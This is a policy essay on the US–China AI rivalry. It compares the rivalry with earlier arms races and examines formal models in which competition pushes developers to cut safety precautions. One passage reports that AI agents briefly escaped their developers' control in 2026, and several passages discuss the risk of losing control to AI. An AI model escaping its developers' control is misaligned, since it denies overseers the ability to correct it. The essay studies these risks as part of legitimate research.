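An AI model's weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Kimi K3's would fit on a portable hard drive. An EUV chipmaking machine is harder to copy. It weighs about 180 tonnes, and someone who stole the drawings would still have to make the parts. A Chinese team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using components from second-hand older machines. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. James reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still made no chips as of August 2026, and that Chinese makers of the simpler DUV machines were then aiming to produce five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

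Espionage has shortened a technological lead before. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped Soviet scientists test an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the Americans, but the Soviet Union first had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model needs only suitable computers to run it, and many states and companies already have them. However, the stolen copy stays as it was while the original developer continues training. Theft is therefore more dangerous when the competition depends on reaching a certain capability than when it depends on staying ahead.

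AI has no single weapon to count, so governments have to rely partly on tests of what models can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that these tests are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them is stronger.

Governments also misjudged their rivals' weapons in earlier periods. In 1909 British ministers overestimated how many battleships Germany would soon have, and ordered eight in a single year. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had almost none. Satellite photographs corrected that mistake after 1960, but they cannot show how capable an AI model is. Analysts can estimate the number of chips in a data centre, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Models that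 can be downloaded are easier to examine than a rival's submarine. American officials could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it themselves, but they cannot do this with models that a Chinese developer keeps for its own use.

AI models change quickly, as Kimi K3's rapid fall down the rankings showed, and many researchers expect the pace to increase. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. The slow growth of physical capacity supports them so far. ASML needed decades to develop EUV, and China took about twenty years to raise its share of magnets from half to nearly all. Control of machines or minerals therefore lasts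 much longer than a lead in models, which can disappear within a year.

### Four rivalries compared

| | Battleships: Britain and Germany, to 1914 | Atomic bomb: United States and Soviet Union | Chips: United States and Japan, 1980s | AI: United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Good: ships were visible and budgets public | Poor at first, better with satellites and treaties | Good: sales and market shares | Poor for models, fair for chips and data centres |
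| Owner | Navies, with many private shipyards | Governments | Private companies, with state support in Japan | Mostly private companies |
| Ease of copying | Ideas spread quickly, but ships needed large yards | Spies took designs, but the material took years | Moderate, through licences and close study | Easy for weights, very hard for the best machines |
| Civilian value | Small | Small for weapons, larger for reactors | Very large | Very large |
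| Time to parity | First German dreadnought after about three years; never equal in number | Four years to a first bomb, about three decades to equal numbers | About a decade to overtake in market share | Models six to nine months behind; EUV machines 2028 at the earliest |

Dreadnoughts were fast, heavily armed battleships named after HMS Dreadnought, the British ship of 1906 that made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

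The AI rivalry is most like the chip rivalry with Japan in who owns the technology and how much it benefits civilians. But Japan was an American ally under American military protection. When its companies took a larger share of the memory-chip market, Washington negotiated a trade agreement, and few people thought the dispute might lead to war. The United States is commercially entangled with China, as it was with Japan, but also has a military rivalry with China that is closer to the one it had with the Soviet Union. None of the three earlier cases combined the two to the same degree, although Britain and Germany were also major trading partners before 1914.

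### The case for continuity

Before the First World War, Britain already had the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe. It dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, shipping finance and shipping insurance, and its officials could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Germany developed wireless to try to escape its dependence on British cables. Within a day or so of the outbreak of war in August 1914, a British ship cut Germany's Atlantic cables, and German messages had to travel by routes on which Britain could intercept them. The best known of the intercepted messages is the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, which proposed an alliance to Mexico and helped bring the United States into the war.

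The historian Nicholas Lambert, on whom Farrell and Newman draw, has shown that Britain also planned to wreck the German economy by cutting it off from the world's trading system. The government began carrying out the plan in 1914 but soon retreated, because it also hurt British business and neutral Americans.

Corporate power predates the digital age. Around 1800, the East India Company, a private trading company with shareholders, governed much of India with an army larger than Britain's own. No AI company has anything comparable. Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773 but took over its Indian possessions only in 1858, after a great rebellion. The state took 85 years to prevail over the company, which offers little reassurance if AI advances as fast as its developers expect.

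The closest precedent for the chip controls comes from the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept a common list of technology that their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. They quarrelled over these controls much as the American and Dutch governments do now. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave way within months. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers, but it remained behind because IBM kept improving them.

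These precedents show that chokepoints, powerful companies and technology embargoes are old. The main change is that the rivals now depend on each other much more. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so American companies lost few customers to an embargo and faced little retaliation. Today, Chinese factories use ASML's machines, ASML's suppliers use Chinese minerals, and the American and Chinese governments can each seriously damage the other country's industry.

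Rendall and colleagues consider it a new danger that people might lose control to AI itself, whereas the dangers of being overtaken by a rival or stumbling into war with one are familiar from past arms races. A battleship or a telegraph cable could help one state dominate another, but it could not act against its owner.

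## Competition, race and arms race: which of them is under way

American officials use "competition", "race" and "arms race" almost interchangeably when they talk about AI, but the choice of word matters for policy. A country that comes second in a competition can still do well, whereas the winner of a race takes most of the prize. A government that believes it is in a race therefore has a reason to take risks, such as cutting safety tests short, that ordinary competition would not justify.

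### Telling the four terms apart

In a competition, two or more parties try to outdo each other at something they all value. It can go on indefinitely, and several of them can gain. A race is a competition with an end point, and reaching it first matters more than how well one does. In an arms race, two or more states build up their militaries in response to each other. Despite the name, an arms race usually has no end point.

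A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this can push states with compatible basic goals into rivalry and even war.

| Term | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Is each party trying to do better than the others at the same thing? | Carmakers selling to the same buyers |
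| Race | Is there a point after which the first to arrive keeps most of the prize? | Landing people on the Moon, 1961–69 |
| Arms race | Would each state build fewer weapons if the other did? | British and German battleships before 1914 |
| Security dilemma | Would both states stop arming if each could be sure the other would not attack? | Two neighbours buying tanks against invasions that neither plans |

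A rivalry can be an arms race without being a security dilemma. Britain rearmed in the 1930s because Germany did, but this was not a security dilemma, since Hitler wanted conquest and no reassurance would have satisfied him. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that even Robert Jervis, the political scientist most closely associated with the security dilemma, concluded that it had not caused the Cold War.

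People can also race towards a finish line that doesn't exist. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* argues that AI will improve continuously, and that a company's announcement of AGI would be mainly a marketing event. If that is right, nobody can win a race to AGI, but companies and governments that believe there is a finish line may still take risks to reach it first.

### Jervis's four cases

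Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that how dangerous this kind of fear is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. To measure the advantage, he suggested asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

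| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first in a crisis | A security dilemma, but a milder one, because states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; peaceful states at least get a warning | Safest: peaceful states can buy defences that frighten nobody |

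Mistakenly believing that the advantage exists can be as dangerous as a real advantage. Before 1914, European generals thought that attack was much stronger than defence and planned to move first. In the war that followed, machine guns and trenches favoured the defenders.

AI belongs in the top row. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite whichever use it serves. Governments can reveal some of their intentions, for example by publishing safety research, but they can't show that a powerful model has no military use.

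Whether attack or defence has the advantage is much harder to settle, and the answer probably differs from one use of AI to another. In biology, attack seems to have the advantage, since designing a pathogen may be quicker than vaccinating a population. In computer security, the owners of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else does, but every hospital and power company that uses it then has to install the repair. Some analysts fear that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could keep submarines hidden even from a superintelligence.

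Jervis also found that states cooperate more readily when being cheated would do them little harm. If AI spreads like electricity, as Ding expects, a government that showed restraint and was deceived could catch up later. It could not catch up if the first state to reach AGI were able to dominate the others permanently. Believing that AGI would bring such dominance therefore makes the security dilemma worse, whether or not the belief is true.

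### The missile gap and the Manhattan Project

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. US intelligence soon predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the presidential election of 1960. In September 1961, after studying new satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

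The United States was reacting to a forecast, so by the test above there was not yet an arms race in these missiles, but one developed within a decade. The Kennedy administration continued a build-up that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, built fast enough to overtake the American total around 1970. The American build-up was not the only cause, but the mistaken belief that a race was already under way helped to start one.

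The people who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, believed they were in a race. Many were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and had given up control of the research. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon.

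The project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the original reason for the project had gone. He left at the end of 1944. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. They didn't go on out of habit alone, since they were still at war with Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But the case shows that a project that has acquired money, staff and other purposes may continue even after people discover that the rival isn't racing.

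### The evidence for a race to AGI

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society sets out the premises behind Washington's strategy: the United States and China are in a decisive race to AGI, whoever gets there first wins a permanent advantage, and the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying technology to China. Showing that the two countries are in such a race requires evidence that both are trying to reach AGI first.

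There is plenty of such evidence on the American side. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both. The language is bipartisan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from President Biden's farewell address, senators of both parties and a House Republican who called the contest an "arms race".

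American companies talk in the same way and spend accordingly. OpenAI has described AI as a race that America "can and must win", and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Early in 2026, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, planned just over $53 billion over three years.

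Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, also name AGI as their goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is the best official evidence that China is pursuing AGI, though exploring paths is a modest commitment.

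### The evidence against it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the fullest case that the race is a myth. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He developed the argument with three co-authors in *When the chips are down* (2026), and one of them summarised it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

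They rely partly on what Chinese leaders have published. The "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a superhuman mind. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that current methods will lead to AGI soon.

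How China has used its resources is better evidence of its aims than its published plans, which can mislead. A state-led attempt to reach AGI by the American route would need a huge amount of compute in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A government that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would hardly let its companies publish their best models, as most leading Chinese companies do.

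But American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending is weaker evidence than it seems that they are not trying to win. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have so few advanced chips. If the shortage ended, their strategy might change.

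Scientific opinion in China is another reason to doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Zhu Songchun directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American obsession with AGI with a Chinese effort on several fronts, including efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines.

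Chinese diplomats present their country as a partner in safety. China's governance plan of July 2025 called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and earlier that year Chinese experts had launched a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes with government support. These steps are consistent with a country that isn't racing, but a country that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down would take them too, so by themselves they are weak evidence of China's intentions.

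American policy doesn't consistently fit a race to AGI either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Nobody who expected AGI to decide the future within a few years would sell a rival the means of building it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American chips and software, which is a contest for market share with no set end.

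### Which terms fit

The United States and China are clearly competing over AI. There is strong evidence that the leading American companies are racing to build AGI, since they say it is close, believe that being first matters enormously, and spend accordingly. Their nearest rivals are one another, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a race among American companies that cite China as the reason for it.

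The evidence for a race between the two governments is much weaker. Many American officials believe there is one, but they and their colleagues disagree about where it ends, and there is no good public sign that Chinese leaders have joined it. A secret Chinese programme is possible, but it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and many of the country's best engineers, which would be hard to hide for long.

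An arms race in military AI is under way and growing. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though that was only about 0.2% of its total request. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category. American officials cite China to justify this spending, and Chinese military writers study American programmes closely. This meets the test of mutual reaction, though China's spending is too secret to compare properly.

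The two countries are also in a security dilemma, most visibly over chips. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, the Brazilian scholar Edemilson Paraná (2026) describes how American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and how Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. He wrote for *Beijing Review*, a magazine owned by the Chinese state, which would like those restrictions lifted, but the sequence of events supports him. The rivalry also has causes other than fear. China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it, and reassurance about AI would not remove that dispute.

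### Can talk create a race?

Many critics say that belief in a race is self-fulfilling. Werner (2024) sets out the steps in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world permanently. Chinese leaders also hear this, and if they believe it, they have to catch up or stop the Americans. Their efforts then seem to confirm the original warning. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge anthology make a similar argument, and add that whether people act on the idea of a race matters more than whether it is accurate.

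The mechanism is plausible, the missile gap is a partial precedent, and a little direct testimony supports it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which begins by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

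So far the prediction has largely failed. American politicians and executives have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and about a race to AGI since at least 2023. If talk alone were enough, Beijing should have started a crash programme by now, but it published "AI Plus" instead. American actions seem to have had more effect than American words, since the chip controls gave Beijing an obvious reason to invest heavily in its own semiconductor industry. The talk is probably dangerous mainly because of the policies it helps to justify.

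American AI companies gain a great deal from the story of an arms race with China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that it brings them government patronage and lets them treat calls for accountability as threats to the national interest. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman had told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

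The campaign has since reached the public. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions a report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

A profitable claim can still be true, however. Werner criticises the companies' language but thinks some of their leaders sincerely believe AI is a winner-takes-all contest, and the leaders' early writings support her view. Nvidia, on the other side, also has a financial interest, since it opposes export controls and would earn more if Washington worried less about China.

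### Planning for the worst

Defenders of a competitive policy can reasonably reply that a prudent government can't rely on a rival's declared intentions, because intentions can change in a year and states sometimes hide them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. American analysts, who overestimated Soviet strength in the missile gap, have also underestimated it. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Glaser has argued in later work that arming can be the right choice even for a state that wants only security, for instance when attack has the advantage or when new technology is making its weapons obsolete.

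A simple calculation shows the force of the reply. Let p be the probability that the rival is racing, L the loss from holding back if it is, and C the harm from racing if it isn't. Racing is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p is greater than C/(C + L). If losing would be nine times as bad as racing needlessly, any chance above 10% that China is racing is enough. This is why people who expect the winner to dominate permanently give little weight to evidence that Beijing probably isn't racing.

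The calculation treats p as fixed, although a government that races may persuade its rival to do the same. It also assumes that racing prevents the loss, but two governments racing each other could both lose control of what they build. If these effects are large, the argument needs much better evidence that China is racing.

A government can also plan for the worst without acting as if it had already happened. It can protect its companies' model weights from theft and prepare to expand quickly, both of which threaten a rival less than an open bid for dominance. It can also gather better intelligence, which finally disproved the missile gap. If Beijing began a race to AGI, it would probably take control of its companies' chips, stop them from publishing their best models and move leading researchers into secret work. American agencies can watch for these moves.

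## The argument that rivalry makes AI development less safe

Two rivals may both hurry to develop AI even if each would prefer to go slowly, because each expects the other to hurry. The argument that rivalry makes AI less safe has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Careless development of frontier AI can cause a catastrophe.
2. Care costs time or capability, a cost known as the safety-performance tradeoff.
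3. Developers and governments set a very high value on arriving first.
4. Rivals cannot bind each other to take care.
5. Each therefore takes less care than it would without a rival.

Nobody in this argument has to be reckless.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that careless development could cause a catastrophe rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. In 2026, AI agents briefly escaped their developers' control and did limited damage, which supports a weaker version of the claim. The argument also depends on care making a difference, so rivalry over speed matters most if alignment is difficult but achievable. If alignment is easy, a hurried developer will manage it too. If it is impossible with current methods, even a careful developer will fail, and the only safe course is not to build the system.

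Careful safety work takes time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. But some safety work also improves the product. Training on human ratings made chatbots both less harmful and much more useful, so companies did not have to choose between the two. The tradeoff between safety and competitiveness is sharpest for long tests, delayed releases and strict security, which customers rarely notice.

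Arriving first may be worth less than people think, since leads in models have been short-lived and customers can switch. But many developers believe that the first AGI will decide a great deal, and they act on that belief. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They call it global Russian roulette when several powers take that risk at once.

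The premise that rivals cannot bind each other is the most doubtful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI advances beyond that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The firms can hold back without a treaty or regulator if their interest in surviving is strong enough.

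*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when each competitor compares waiting with deploying, so it deters nobody from deploying, however large it is.

The two models differ in whether one competitor's restraint makes anyone safer. Waiting helps a great deal if the rival would wait too, but it protects nobody if the rival would certainly release the same dangerous system next month. Fudenberg and Koh add that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Some progress is already hidden because the American companies use unreleased models internally.

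### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

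A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard.
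- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* and finish first. This is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Cutting safety is worthwhile when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore set safety no higher than *D*/*e*, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e* when *D* is below *e*. With a larger lead, it can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers it as a special case of a more general model.

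Capability and safety share one scale, so a lead of 0.5 is worth as much speed as half of all possible precautions. The formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. In the top row, two equal teams with any enmity at all abandon every precaution. Real developers don't behave like that, partly because they can't be sure that a little less testing will win them the race.

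Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. To see how much it matters, take teams with the highest enmity and capabilities spread evenly at random between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these average risks:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

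A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' strength cannot tell whether cutting corners will win it the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. Once it learns that a rival is close behind, it is strongly tempted to cut corners. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it is safer for teams to share all this information than for each to know only its own strength.

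Extra teams usually add to the danger, as the table shows. But they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

### What later models changed

Luck matters in research, so it is unrealistic to assume that the better-placed team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a formula in which state *i*'s chance of beating state *j* is e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)). Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is, and e is about 2.718. With *m* = 6, a state whose *k* is 0.1 higher has a 65% chance of winning. As *m* rises without limit, that chance approaches 100%.

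They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. They also largely reversed the warning about information. A state that learns its rival's strength may find that the two are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or find that they are close and drop its precautions. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In their main worked example, openness about rivals' strength is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6.

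Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They contrast Sputnik, a public success that made the Americans speed up, with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race with its neighbours. But those neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb anyway.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can delay deploying a new technology. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The model produces two surprising results.

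Safety research can raise the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle into using only safer versions, and the total risk falls sharply. Reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore lead them to take much greater risks. When enmity is high, states use their riskiest versions anyway, so safer technology is more likely to reduce the total risk.

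A close race can also be safer than an uneven one. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up has room to be careful. The danger comes from a very hostile laggard with fairly good technology, which can win only by cutting corners. In the Armstrong model, a wider lead always reduces the risk, but in Stafford and colleagues' model the effect depends on how capable and how hostile the laggard is. China, which is a few months behind and convinced that Washington wants to hold it back, closely fits the description of a capable laggard. However, Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow such gaps.

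The number of competitors also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Competing developers have two separate reasons to go too fast. Each wants to win, and each considers only part of the danger it creates for everyone. Gan (2026) tried to measure both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

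Gan's model covers the "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies put half of their compute into making models more capable and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

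In this calculation, a company accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under a common rule, the delay must remove at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the companies prefer profits now to profits later. A competing company requires at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to 8.25% a month, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger, and 7.5 from the contest.

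The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Starting instead by making each company count all the danger from its own research cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%.

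These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. If the chance were below about 12%, Gan's companies would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest, because they are impatient and each ignores part of the danger. The common rule would cut research to 0.06% of compute, nearly stopping it. The model leaves out income from customers and competition from abroad.

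Two of its results are still useful because they don't depend on the exact numbers. First, when Gan raises every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Second, if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

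*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired 338 participants in a game. In each round they could choose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

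Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%. If an opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same nearly doubled. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from heads of companies or governments.

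### Windscale and Apollo 1

Two Cold War accidents can be used to test the argument outside the laboratory. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres, and later studies estimated that the release caused around 240 cases of cancer.

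Haste shaped Windscale from the start. Britain built the two reactors there to make plutonium for an atomic bomb, after a 1946 American law ended the two countries' wartime nuclear cooperation. The designers cooled them with air blown through the core and out of a chimney, partly because a closed system would have taken longer to build. By 1957 the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent one, so the reactors had to make tritium as well, using cartridges with fewer protective layers than the first version.

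The immediate cause was technical. Graphite in a reactor stores energy when neutrons strike it, and operators have to release that energy from time to time by heating the core. The operators at this reactor had lengthened the interval between releases, and their instruments did not measure the hottest places. The official inquiry under William Penney, the physicist who led the bomb programme, found that they had applied a second heating too soon and too fast. It also criticised the instruments and the organisation.

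Rivalry therefore contributed a good deal to the Windscale fire, through the reactor's design and the pressure for output, but gaps in knowledge also contributed. Britain was behind the Soviet Union, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, and much of Britain's hurry came from a wish to regain American cooperation. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret because he feared that publishing it would harm that effort, so competition for standing also limited what the public could learn from the accident.

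The Apollo 1 fire has a clearer link to a race. On 27 January 1967 it killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal in Florida. Their cabin held pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, along with a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so they could not get out in time. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never identified the exact source. Because the rocket carried no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

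President Kennedy had promised to land people on the Moon before 1970, largely to beat the Soviet Union, and the contractor had delivered the spacecraft with many changes unfinished. The flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule. But haste probably explains the unfinished wiring and the neglected warnings better than it explains the choice of pure oxygen. NASA had used oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft because it made the cabin lighter and simpler, and engineers had grown complacent after using it safely.

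NASA then stopped crewed flights for about 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the air in the cabin on the launch pad, and the United States still reached the Moon first. A leader can sometimes pause for a long time without losing the race. The Soviet programme was under similar pressure. In April 1967 it launched Soyuz 1 despite known faults, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the capsule's parachute failed.

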